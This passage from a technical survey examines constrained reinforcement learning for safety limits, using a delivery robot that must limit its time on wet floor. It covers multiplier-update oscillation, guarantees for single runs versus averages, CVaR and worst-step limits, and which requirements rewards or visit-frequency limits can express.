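4. Run the new policy and estimate the density of each state. A visit at step t of a run counts γᵗ, and the total is averaged over the runs. In a continuous space, each visit also counts toward nearby states.
5. Change each σ₊ by a step size times (density − upper bound) and each σ₋ by the step size times (lower bound − density), but never let a multiplier go below zero.
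6. Repeat from step 2 until all bounds hold and every positive multiplier belongs to a state that is exactly at its bound.

Suppose we run this on the robot, with occupancy in place of density, a limit of 0.09, a step size of 0.1 and perfect training in each round. In the first round the charge is 0, so the robot always cuts. Its occupancy is 0.81 over the limit, and the charge rises by 0.081. The next four rounds go the same way and bring the charge to 0.405. Now the robot never cuts, and the charge drops by 0.009 to 0.396. The robot then always cuts again, which raises the charge to 0.477, and it takes nine rounds without cutting for the charge to return to 0.396. From then on, the robot always cuts in one round out of ten and never cuts in the other nine. The average occupancy over a cycle is 0.09, but neither policy has that occupancy, and the loop never meets its stopping condition.

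Qin and colleagues prove that their method converges to nearly the right multipliers even if each round of training is imperfect. The proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which the original problem doesn't have because reward is linear in density. They suggest adding a regularization term, which is similar to an entropy bonus, but this slightly changes the problem. The guarantee also covers only the multipliers and the optimal value, not how often the policy visits each state. The robot can still end up always cutting when its penalty is within 0.01 of the right one.

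Qin and colleagues' experiments show that their method can work well on larger problems. They simulated the Manhattan fleet from their opening example with 1,024 intersections and 2,000 vehicles, each choosing its direction and charging time. One requirement kept vehicles out of low-battery states, which pushed them to charge, and the other capped the crowd at each station. Over ten trials, they compared their method with three that limit expected costs. All four kept the batteries charged, but only theirs kept the stations under their caps, and it also earned the most. In a simulation of an electric motor, their policy cut the power when the motor got hot. One of the other methods, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which tunes a penalty automatically, stopped raising the power but didn't reduce it, so the motor stayed hot.

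The delivery van experiment was the most direct test of the multiplier updates. Each service point had a minimum density. Qin and colleagues compared step 5 with a random search that draws many sets of multipliers, keeps those with the fewest violations and draws new sets around them. They stopped any search that reached 600 seconds.

| Service points | Minimum density | Random search | Multiplier updates |
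|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 164 s | 1.4 s |
| 10 | 0.5 | 466 s | 4.3 s |
| 20 | 0.1 | 227 s | 3.4 s |
| 20 | 0.5 | no solution | 5.3 s |
| 100 | 0.1 | 162 s | 3.5 s |
| 100 | 0.5 | no solution | 154 s |

The updates solved all nine problems, including three with a minimum of 0.3, and the random search solved six. The updates found shorter routes in five of those six. Random search is a fairly weak baseline, but it resembles how a designer tries out penalties by hand, which would mean finding a hundred numbers for a hundred service points. The updates are faster because they use the density at each point to decide which bonus to raise.

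### Are per-state limits impractical as separate costs?

Qin and colleagues object that limiting every state would require too many separate cost and value functions, but their own algorithm seems to support a narrower conclusion.

The visit-limit method also has a bound and a multiplier for every state, but it avoids separate value functions. It adds all the penalties and bonuses into one adjusted reward, learns one value function for that reward, and measures visits by counting. A cost-based method can do the same. Let cost k be 1 in state k and 0 elsewhere, with multiplier λₖ. Then the sum of λₖ times cost k is a penalty of λₖ in state k, which is equivalent to σ₊. For 137 charging stations, this takes 137 counters and 137 multipliers. The objection therefore applies to algorithms that learn a value function for every cost, but not to cost limits in general.

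This changes little in continuous spaces. Qin and colleagues update the multipliers at a finite sample of states and interpolate between them, so in practice they also enforce a finite number of limits. On the Mars rover task, which has a single limit, RCPO did about as well as their method. The Manhattan result is harder to interpret because they converted the density limits into cost limits for the other methods. If the conversion put one limit on the total across all stations, a method could meet that limit and still crowd one station, and the fault would lie in the specification rather than the algorithm.

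A neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state, as studied in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tends to make training less stable than a single multiplier does, partly because it generalizes from hazards to the safe states next to them and penalizes those states too heavily. *EigenSafe* (2025) calls in theory for a multiplier that varies with state and action, but a single number worked in practice because it grew large enough to enforce safety. That result is reassuring for a designer who wants as few violations as possible everywhere, but a single multiplier would not help with the charging stations, because each has its own capacity.

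### When the multiplier swings

The robot's cycle of one wet round and nine dry ones is an extreme case of a common failure. In most deep learning methods the policy changes a little at each update instead of jumping to the optimum, but the multiplier still lags behind. It keeps rising while the policy is over the limit, so by the time the policy complies, the multiplier is too high and the policy overshoots, dropping below the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw the same lag in their three-state example, where a region's multiplier rises when the agent spends too little time there. One multiplier passed the critical value at about update 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about update 390,000. In between, the agent fell further behind on the time it had to spend in that region.

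A smaller step size does not solve the problem. De Cooman and Suykens warn that slow updates leave the policy violating the constraint for many iterations, while fast ones make the multipliers oscillate or overshoot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about slow multipliers. Noise makes the problem worse, because the solver estimates the visit rate from a limited batch of runs. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) points out that most earlier work tries to stabilize the optimization around this noisy signal and pays less attention to what goes into the multiplier.

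Plotting the visit rate and the multiplier together over training makes these swings easy to see. An average over the whole training run can hide them, because it can meet the limit even when none of the individual policies does. Before deployment, the designer should measure the occupancy of the one policy that will run, using fresh runs. If visit rates differ widely between late checkpoints, the solver has probably not settled.

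The usual remedy comes from control engineering. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the standard update is an integral controller, which responds to the accumulated past excess. It adds a term for the current excess, which acts at once, and a term for how fast the excess is changing, which acts before the policy crosses the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The standard update and the PID update are special cases of this method. It reduced oscillation in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work. The work on multiplier networks adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which affects the policy immediately while the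 multiplier is still adjusting.

*Position* includes a small non-convex problem on which no fixed penalty gives the right answer and the plain multiplier update doesn't converge. With enough damping, the update found the right answer at every limit tested. But the damping coefficient is another number to tune, which *Position* lists as a reason such methods are not yet as routine as ordinary training.

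Another remedy is to average the policies that the solver produces, but the result depends on how they are averaged. If the robot picks one of its ten policies at random before each run, its expected occupancy of the wet floor is 0.09, but in one run in ten it is on the wet floor from the second step on. Averaging the ten occupancy measures and dividing by each state's total occupancy gives a stationary policy that cuts from safe floor with probability 1/91 and never leaves the wet floor once there. Averaging the action probabilities gives the robot that cuts with probability 0.1, which works here only because the robot's next position depends on its action alone. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that averaging is also difficult with neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their policies, and storing every network is impractical.

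They prefer to keep updating the multiplier after training. The agent learns how to behave for every value of the multiplier, which rises during deployment when the agent falls behind on a requirement and drops when it is ahead. They prove that the long-run shares of time meet the requirements with probability 1 and that the reward is close to optimal. In a test that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 simulated runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. However, the agent still switches between extreme policies. A robot controlled this way would spend stretches of time on wet floor followed by longer stretches on dry floor, which a manager may or may not mind.

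### Staying within the limit while learning

Even a solver that converges can break the limit before it does. Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in early iterations and say that their algorithm doesn't guarantee compliance during training. This happens in the robot's first five rounds because all penalties start at zero, so the first policies are the same as they would be with no limit. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but in a real building every early round would put the robot on wet floor.

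Starting with high multipliers would help, but the designer would have to guess them. Li and colleagues estimate costs pessimistically to get their high-probability guarantee for every policy tried. For each candidate policy, they add a margin for uncertainty to the estimated cost and run the policy only if the total is within the limit. They estimate rewards optimistically, which draws the agent toward actions it hasn't tried much. As the agent collects data, the margins shrink and more policies qualify.

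The agent starts by running the known safe policy, while the margins are large. For the robot, this policy is to always go round, which has an occupancy of 0 and leaves the full 0.09 for experimenting. Even if every unknown action led to wet floor forever, the robot would stay within 0.09 on average if it departed from the safe policy in only 9% of its runs. A known policy exactly at the limit would leave no room to experiment.

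The guarantee applies to expected cost, so a single run can still go over the limit. The loss of reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T runs. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, a cautious estimate of the cost preserves the guarantee. If the designer knows neither, the agent has to find a safe policy first, and the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent learns. These results hold for a finite number of states and actions and don't cover the neural networks in most of the experiments above, so a team that trains a large network on a real robot can't rely on them directly.

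### When a plain penalty is enough

A penalty is the better choice when the designer knows how much the harm matters relative to the reward. If each wet step leads to cleaning and repairs worth 0.3 in units of reward, the robot should always cut, and a limit of 0.09 would needlessly reduce its reward. *Position* likewise recommends penalties for preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. It argues, among other things, that constraints improve accountability, because lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning, whereas anyone can see that a limit has gone from 1% to 2%.

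A penalty also works when the designer wants no visits at all and the agent can avoid them. Any penalty above 0.4 keeps the delivery robot off the wet floor, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) extends this to limits above zero by including in the state how much of the limit the agent has used. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy then meets the limit, though it may not be the best policy that does. In practice, a very large penalty can stop an agent from learning its task.

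Finally, the loss from a crude penalty may be too small to matter. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot never cuts and its return is 6, compared with 6.36 for the best policy within the limit. A manager who doesn't mind slightly slower deliveries can accept that 6% loss and avoid using a solver and setting its step size and damping. This makes sense only if the unused allowance would have earned little extra reward.

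## What an average limit guarantees for a single run

The wet-floor limit of 0.09 applies to an average over all the runs the robot might have. The manager may be thinking of one robot on one morning. At least three policies meet the limit exactly, with the same start on safe floor and γ = 0.9:

- **A:** the robot cuts with probability 0.1 at every step.
- **B:** the robot tosses one coin before it sets out. With probability 0.1 it always cuts, and otherwise it always goes round.
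- **C:** the robot cuts from safe floor with probability 1/91, or about 0.011, and never leaves wet floor once it is there.

| Over 50 moves, unless stated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of W (discounted, endless run) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Runs that enter W | 99.5% | 10% | 42% |
| Average number of wet steps | 5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| Average number in the worst 10% of runs | 9.0 | 50 | 45.8 |

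All three have an expected return of 6.36. C is the stationary policy with the same state-action occupancy as B (0.01 for cutting from S, 0.9 for going round from S and 0.09 for cutting from W), so B and C satisfy exactly the same limits on occupancy.

A designer can end up with B or C by accident. A robot that picks one of its solver's ten alternating policies before each run behaves much like B, and averaging the occupancies of those ten policies produces C. How the three rank depends on the harm. If a single wet step ruins the parcel, B is the best, because 90% of its runs stay dry. If the motor fails after twenty wet steps, A is by far the safest.

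### Scoring the average run and averaging the scores

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues study this difference in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for any function F that scores visit frequencies. Let dₙ be the frequencies observed over n runs, and d their expected value. The "infinite trials" objective, F(d), is the score of the expected frequencies, while the "finite trials" objective, E[F(dₙ)], is the expected score of the observed frequencies. They point out that most research optimizes the first, although a system in the real world often gets only one run.

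The score of the expected occupancy can differ from the expected score of a single run when F is curved. Suppose the manager wants the robot to match a trusted policy's wet-floor share of 0.09, and scores each miss by its square, (d(W) − 0.09)². All three policies score 0 on expected occupancy. The expected score of a single run is the variance of its discounted share, which is 0.004 for A, 0.037 for C and 0.073 for B. By Jensen's inequality, the score of an average is never higher than the average of the scores when F is convex.

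How much can a designer lose by optimizing the wrong one? Suppose F never changes by more than L times the total absolute change in the frequencies. Mutti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n)

for runs of T steps in a problem with S states. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Its absolute size is not much use. For the robot with 50 steps and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 1,150L for a single run, while no two sets of frequencies can differ in score by more than 2L. The bound only drops below 2L at about 330,000 runs.

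The better evidence that the loss is real comes from three deliberately simple experiments by Mutti and colleagues. Each uses 1,000 runs to compare the best policy for one run with the best policy for the average.

- **Exploration.** The agent has six steps to spread its visits evenly over three states. The single-run policy remembers where it has been and achieves a perfectly even spread every time. The other policy randomizes in all three states, so some of its runs are uneven.
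- **Investment.** Over five steps, the agent chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and its score is the average reward in the worst 40% of runs. The single-run policy reacts to how the run has gone so far, and does significantly better.
- **Imitation.** The agent has twelve steps to match an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The single-run policy matches these shares exactly, while the other misses them in some runs.

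In all three, the better policy is deterministic and uses memory. Stationary policies are enough when the score depends only on expected occupancy, but they may not be enough when it applies to each run.

### Why limits on visits escape the gap

A visit limit is linear in d, so computing the share of visits in each run and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the runs first. The expected wet-floor share is 0.09 over one run, ten runs or a million. Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the two objectives agree. A designer who wants to control the average can therefore optimize expected occupancy without any error from the number of runs.

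But "this run's share is at most 0.09" is a yes-or-no condition, and occupancy doesn't determine how often it holds. B and C have identical occupancy measures, but B breaks the condition in 10% of runs and C in 22%. The average gives only the bound from Markov's inequality. Because a share can't be negative, at most a fraction 0.09/x of runs can have a share of x or more. The highest possible share is 0.9, for a robot that always cuts, so the limit allows up to 10% of runs to be that bad, and B reaches that figure exactly.

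An average is still the right thing to limit when harm adds up across many runs. Suppose a thousand robots follow B and each tosses its own coin. About a hundred of them will spend the day on wet floor, but the fleet's average share will typically be within 0.01 of 0.09, so the limit controls the total cleaning bill. This requires each robot to toss separately. If the operator picks one of the solver's ten policies and installs it on every robot, the fleet's average share is as unpredictable as a single robot's.

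### Longer runs don't always help

With discounting, the gap remains however long a run lasts, as Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*. Mutti and colleagues had suggested that it fades over infinite runs. Late steps carry almost no weight, so even an infinite run contains only a limited amount of information. For a strongly convex F, Santos, Sardinha and Melo prove that the gap is at least a constant times the variance of a single run's occupancy, divided by the number of runs. With the squared score above, that constant is 1 and the gap equals the bound.

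For undiscounted long-run averages, the gap depends on whether runs can get stuck in different sets of states. If every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting, all runs of a given policy spend the same long-run share of time in each state, and the gap disappears. If there are several such sets, a run may settle in one and never visit the others. In an example from Santos and colleagues, the first move sends the agent to one of two states permanently. When they added a small chance of jumping from any state to any other, the long-run gap closed in all their examples, but the discounted gap remained.

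A and B differ in the same way. Every long run of A is wet for about 10% of its steps. B also averages 10%, but each of its runs is either wet from the second step on or dry throughout. Designers should therefore be most suspicious of an average limit when a hazard is hard to leave.

### Giving the agent its remaining allowance

To keep every run within a limit, the agent has to know how much of the limit it has used. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with two routes through a hazardous area. Either route is acceptable from start to finish, but the routes cross, and switching routes at the crossing can take the robot over its limit. The right direction at the crossing therefore depends on how the robot got there, which it can't tell from its position alone.

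The remedy is to add the remaining allowance z to the state. It starts at the full allowance and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

where cₜ is the cost of the current step. The division by γ restates what is left in terms of the next step, so the update doesn't need to know the time. The run is within its limit as long as z never goes below zero. In *Sauté RL* (2022), an earlier method from the same group, this variable replaces the constraint, and a reshaped objective discourages the agent from overspending. Since the allowance is just a starting value of z, one trained policy can work with several different allowances.

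For the delivery robot, an occupancy limit of 0.09 allows 0.9 discounted visits. After the first step on safe floor, z has grown to 1. If the robot cuts on its first move, the wet step reduces z to 0, so the robot goes round from then on. Every run then has an occupancy of exactly 0.09, so the policy is guaranteed to meet the limit in each run, and its return is 6.36, the same as for A, B and C.

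A much worse policy also satisfies the limit in every run. If the robot waits, z keeps growing, and by step 23 it exceeds 10, which is enough to cover staying on wet floor forever. That policy has an occupancy of 0.089 in every run and a return of 6.35. A limit that holds in every run still has the flaws of discounting, so a designer who wants to cap the actual number of visits should set γ to 1 in the update and fix the length of the run. With an allowance of five and a run of 50 moves, the robot can then take at most five wet steps.

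The memory this takes depends on what the designer wants to control. If F scores the whole pattern of visits, the agent may need to track all of it. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that adding the run's occupancy so far to the state is enough for an optimal policy over runs of a fixed length. But the number of such states grows rapidly with the length of the run, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They prove the problem is NP-hard by rewriting another NP-hard problem, deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, as a planning problem of this kind. At each state the agent includes or skips a number, and F is zero only if the chosen numbers add up to the target.

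They therefore plan during the run, with a tree search that looks ahead from the current state. The search beat the best policy for expected occupancy in eight of nine test settings and tied in the ninth. When the task was to imitate an expert on a small icy grid, for example, the average squared distance from the expert's occupancy fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The search needs a simulator and ran 4,000 iterations for each of the agent's steps.

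A limit on hazard visits is much easier, because only the total matters. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for runs of fixed length, a policy that uses only the current state, the running total and the time can reproduce the distribution of totals of any policy with full memory. Their theorem is about rewards, but it also applies to a count of wet steps. With an allowance of five, the counter takes six values, so the robot's two positions become twelve combinations of position and remaining allowance.

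Several hazards with separate allowances need a counter each, and the number of combinations multiplies with every counter added. Twenty counters with six values each have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ combinations. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) calls the extra dimension a "seemingly big price" even for a single counter, since the agent has to learn which actions are safe at each level of allowance. A neural network can take each counter as an extra input and generalize between levels, but the result is no longer exact.

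### What the extra state does in practice

Adding the allowance z to the state can help even when the limit is still an average. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pendulum under a limit on average cost, using a standard multiplier method with default settings. Without z, the method had trouble converging. With it, average cost almost never exceeded the limit. They saw a similar improvement with the PID multiplier updates on a navigation task with a large hazard in front of the goal, though with only three training runs per setting. Their explanation is that an agent without z learns about a violation only after the run, while an agent with z can see at every step how close it is to one. However, adding z doesn't turn an average limit into a limit on every run unless the designer also changes the constraint.

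Sootla and colleagues also tried tightening the allowance at the start of training and relaxing it gradually, for example from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. On standard robot benchmarks, this gave about the same reward as the PID method and usually lower safety costs during training, but it needed more data. Some individual runs still broke the limit, even under a constraint that was supposed to hold with probability 1. The researchers say that an initial burst of violations is unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment, and that their method has no provable safety guarantee.

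Noise can also prevent any policy from guaranteeing a useful limit on every run. Suppose the corridor is so narrow that the robot slips onto wet floor on 5% of its moves, whatever it does. Over 50 moves, it exceeds five wet steps in about 4% of runs, and no policy can bring that to zero. The smallest allowance it can meet with certainty is 50, which every run meets anyway. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits Castellano and coauthors with characterizing this smallest allowance for tasks that end and have zero-one damage. A designer should work it out before demanding certainty and, if it is too large, limit how often bad runs happen instead of forbidding them.

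### Limits on the worst runs

The most common way to do this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it for a cost Z and a tail fraction ε as

CVaR(Z) = E[Z | Z is at or above its (1 − ε) quantile]

and requires it to stay below a threshold. With ε = 0.1 and Z the number of wet steps in 50 moves, the last row of the table at the start of this section gives the values: 9.0 for A, 50 for B and 45.8 for C. A threshold of 10 admits A and rejects the other two. It also ensures that at least 90% of runs have ten wet steps or fewer, since the average of the worst tenth can't be lower than the best run in it. What happens inside that tenth is less certain. A policy that is wet throughout in 2% of runs and dry in the rest also has a CVaR of 10.

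B and C have the same occupancy measure but different CVaRs, so occupancy does not determine CVaR, and the small linear program from earlier no longer applies. To do as well as possible, the agent must also have the running total in its state.

Many papers use a parameter α in place of ε, but its meaning varies, which can change the limit greatly. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), CVaR covers the worst 1 − α of runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first defines CVaR over the worst α, then gives a weighting formula that covers the worst 1 − α. If a designer sets α to 0.1 to cover the worst 10% of runs, but the formula covers the worst 1 − α, the average is taken over the worst 90% and B's score falls from 50 to 5.6.

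The papers also differ in what Z adds up. The navigation paper uses the undiscounted cost of a whole run, which is usually what a designer has in mind, while the 2025 paper discounts it. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the CVaR of the cost of a single step, once the system has settled into its long-run behavior. That makes sense for graded costs, such as the temperature of a motor, but for zero-one costs it adds nothing to a limit on the average, because the distribution of a single step's cost depends only on the long-run share of hazard steps.

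Tails also take more data to measure. In a batch of 100 runs, the solver has only ten from which to estimate the worst tenth. Testing has the same problem. A designer who tries B in 20 runs has a 12% chance of never seeing a wet step. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of runs exceed an allowance, the designer needs about 300 test runs that all stay within it.

### Limits on the worst step

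Some harms, such as dropping a glass, happen in a single step, so a limit on a run's total cost doesn't suit them. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the highest cost of any step in a run. The method includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only the amount by which a new step exceeds it. These increases add up to the run's highest cost, so ordinary methods for limiting a sum can limit the maximum.

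An earlier method limited the expected value of this maximum, which leaves open how often a run exceeds it. The new one requires

mean + k × variance ≤ w

for the run's highest cost, where w is the threshold and the designer chooses k. The highest cost then stays within w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. This holds for any distribution, which makes it conservative. If the variance is 0.01 and equals ψ, then 95% confidence requires k to be about 44, and the mean has to be 4.4 standard deviations below the threshold. For a normal distribution, 1.6 would be enough.

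The formula gives a confidence of zero when some policy has the same highest cost in every run, because ψ is then zero. The delivery robot has such a policy, always going round, and it is perfectly safe. Multiplying k by the standard deviation instead of the variance would fix this weakness, because the confidence would then be 1 − 1/(k² + 1) whatever the variance is.

In simulated locomotion tasks, Zhao and colleagues report high rewards with fewer violations than existing methods, and the agent needs no prior knowledge of how the robot moves. Their theorem guarantees the stated confidence after each update, but the algorithm they ran differs from the one the theorem covers. They tune some terms of the bound as settings, and they replace a maximum over states with an average because it made training more stable. Sometimes no update satisfies the constraints, and the algorithm then only tries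 to reduce the cost. The experiments are evidence that the approach works in those tasks, but a designer can't quote the theorem's probability for the trained policy and has to measure on fresh runs how often it meets the limits.

With zero-one costs, the highest cost is 1 in every run that touches wet floor and 0 in every other run. A limit on the worst step therefore limits the chance of touching wet floor at all. This reverses the ranking of the three policies. B touches wet floor in 10% of runs, C in 42%, and A in nearly all.

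## Which safety requirements visit frequencies can express

Two of the robot's policies had the same occupancy measure, yet one touched wet floor in 10% of runs and the other in 42%. Only the first satisfies a rule that at most 20% of runs may touch wet floor, so no condition on the occupancy measure can express that rule. A designer can look for pairs of policies like this before writing a requirement down.

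### Testing a requirement with a coin

A designer can first look for two policies that have the same occupancy measure, only one of which is acceptable. If such a pair exists, no function of occupancy can express the requirement, and the designer has to add information to the state.

If there is no such pair, the next test is to mix two policies by having the agent toss a coin before each run to decide which to follow. The mixture's occupancy measure is an average of the two policies' measures. If every mixture of policies that meet the requirement also meets it, the acceptable measures form a convex set. If, in addition, every mixture of policies that break the requirement also breaks it, the boundary of that set is flat and one linear limit is enough.

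A single limit on visit frequency can express "at most 5% of time near people." An even mixture of policies that spend 3% and 5% of their time near people complies, as both policies do, and an even mixture of policies at 6% and 10% violates the limit, as both policies do. "At most 5% of time in each of two rooms" needs two limits, because mixing two policies that break this rule can produce one that complies. If one policy spends 8% of its time in the first room and none in the second, and another does the reverse, both break the rule, but an even mixture of them spends 4% in each room and complies.

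The requirement "Keep one of the two corridors free of robots, so that staff can always use it" is not convex. Robots can meet it by always using the north corridor or always using the south one, but a mixture of these two policies leaves neither corridor free. The designer can still handle this by solving the problem once with each corridor closed to robots and keeping the better policy. Ten such choices would require solving 1,024 problems.

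### Convex functions of occupancy

Convex requirements include every set of linear limits and curved conditions too. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives examples, such as keeping the occupancy measure within a fixed distance of an expert's. If distance is the largest or total absolute difference between the two, the problem is still a linear program. Straight-line distance makes it a second-order cone program, which existing solvers also handle.

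A curved function can also be the objective. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats the general case, maximizing a concave function of occupancy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the linear case, and safety limits enter as penalties on violations. Such a penalty behaves differently from a flat charge per wet step. Suppose the robot pays k times the square of its excess over 0.09. Above the limit, its average reward is

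0.6 + 0.4 d(W) − k (d(W) − 0.09)²

which is highest when the excess is 0.2/k. With k = 10 the robot settles at an occupancy of 0.11, and with k = 200 at 0.091. A flat charge made it always cut or never cut. The squared penalty picks out one occupancy near the limit, though always slightly over it, so the designer has to aim a little lower or impose the limit itself.

The word "convex" in this field's name can mislead. Mutti and colleagues use it only to contrast with "linear", and their functions may be convex, concave or neither. Maximizing a concave function of occupancy, or minimizing a convex one, has no merely local optima where a solver could get stuck. Other combinations can have such optima, so a designer should check whether the function is convex or concave before relying on a solver's guarantee.

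### Arbitrary functions of occupancy

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) address how much a designer can express with no restriction on the function. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, they compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and determine, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second. They count one as able to express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can.

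One of their theorems shows that arbitrary functions of occupancy are exactly as expressive as arbitrary functions of the probability distribution over whole runs. A stationary policy's occupancy measure determines the policy in every state it visits, by the division in the first section. The policy and the transition probabilities then determine the probability of every run. Conversely, the distribution over runs determines the occupancy measure by definition.

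The theorem includes a third equivalent, an arbitrary function of the expected returns of several reward functions. The proof uses one reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which gives a reward of 1 for that transition and 0 otherwise. The expected returns are then the entries of the occupancy measure. A warehouse with 1,000 cells and five actions would need five million reward functions. In a known environment, 5,000 would be enough, one for each state-action pair, because the transition probabilities determine how each pair's occupancy divides among next states. That is still far more than anyone can specify by hand, and Subramani and colleagues concede that optimizing so many may be infeasible.

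The theorem also depends on the policies being stationary. Take the rule that at most 20% of runs may touch wet floor, over 50 moves. A stationary robot that cuts from safe floor with probability q stays dry with probability (1 − q)⁵⁰, so q can be at most 0.0045. Since q is d(S, cut) divided by d(S), the rule becomes

d(S, cut) ≤ 0.0045 d(S)

which is even linear. But the robot that tosses one coin before setting out, and always cuts with probability 0.1, meets the original rule and breaks the translated one, because its ratio is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. In an appendix, Subramani and colleagues confirm that once policies may use memory, occupancy can no longer express everything that some much simpler formalisms can.

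### Thresholds

Subramani and colleagues also prove that some objectives are functions of occupancy but not averages of scores given to runs. Their example is to make a certain run happen with at least a given probability, with no benefit from exceeding it. A function applied to the expected return can express this by giving 1 at or above 0.5 and 0 below. A score for individual runs can't, because it would have to rate the wanted run above the others, and the agent would then gain by making that run as likely as possible.

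A visit limit has the same form. Suppose one random toss before the run decides whether the robot always cuts across the wet floor, with probability x, or always goes round. Its occupancy of wet floor is 0.9x, so the limit of 0.09 allows x up to 0.1. However the designer scores runs, the average score is linear in x, so it can't stay level or rise up to 0.1 and then fall. Even a score that takes the whole run into account therefore can't replace a limit on the average, which extends the earlier result about fixed penalties.

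### Rewards and temporal logic

Linear temporal logic expresses conditions on whole runs using "and", "or", "not", "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is true or false of each run, and the agent maximizes the probability that the formula is true. Subramani and colleagues compare linear temporal logic with Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition.

Under the formula "never on wet floor", a robot that always goes around the wet floor scores 1. A robot that cuts across it with probability 0.001 at every step scores 0, because over an endless run it is certain to step on wet floor. A discounted return can't drop this abruptly, because a tiny change in the policy changes it only slightly. So no Markov reward can rank the robot that stays dry first and all the others equal.

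The practical loss is small. A manager rarely wants a formula that treats a robot that cuts once in a thousand steps the same as one that always cuts. Any penalty above 0.4 also makes the dry robot the only optimum. Subramani and colleagues compare whole policy rankings rather than optimal policies because training often stops short of the optimum, so the order of imperfect policies matters.

Formulas are limited too, because in an environment without chance they can sort deterministic policies into at most two grades. Each such policy produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. The delivery robot's policies fall into three grades, with returns of 6, 7.89 and 9.6, so no formula can put all three in order.

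### The "exclusive or" task

Some requirements depend on the combination of actions the agent takes in different states. Suppose a robot shuttles between two gates, starts at either with equal probability, and opens or shuts each gate as it passes. It should leave exactly one gate open. Of the four deterministic policies, the two that open one gate and shut the other are acceptable, and the two that open both or shut both are not.

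Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward expresses this task. The argument is short when the states are visited equally often. A policy's return is then proportional to the sum of its rewards at the two gates. The combined return of the two acceptable policies includes each of the four possible rewards once, and so does that of the two unacceptable policies. The two totals are therefore equal, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

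Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, in which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. This helps if, for example, the only mistake is to shut both gates, because a reward for each opened gate is then enough. It doesn't help with the exclusive or, because the returns of the two acceptable policies still add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones.

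*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact criterion. A set of policies is the full set of optima for some reward only if each state has its own list of allowed actions and every way of choosing from the lists is acceptable. A designer can check this by combining actions from different acceptable policies into a patchwork policy and seeing whether it is also acceptable. In the gates example, the patchwork can open both gates, so the requirement fails. "Always move in the same direction" also fails, since a patchwork can go left in one cell and up in the next.

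Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that rewards could express only some of the sets. Rewards could express fewer sets when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The paper also provides a linear program that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The analysis assumes a finite environment, a known discount factor and deterministic policies.

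A limit on visits comes closer to expressing the requirement. If the robot must open a gate on exactly half of all steps, the two acceptable policies qualify and the other deterministic policies don't, because they open a gate on every step or on none. But a robot that flips a fair coin at each gate also qualifies, and it opens both gates on a quarter of its round trips. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two acceptable policies' measures, so any convex condition that allows both of them also allows the coin-flipping policy.

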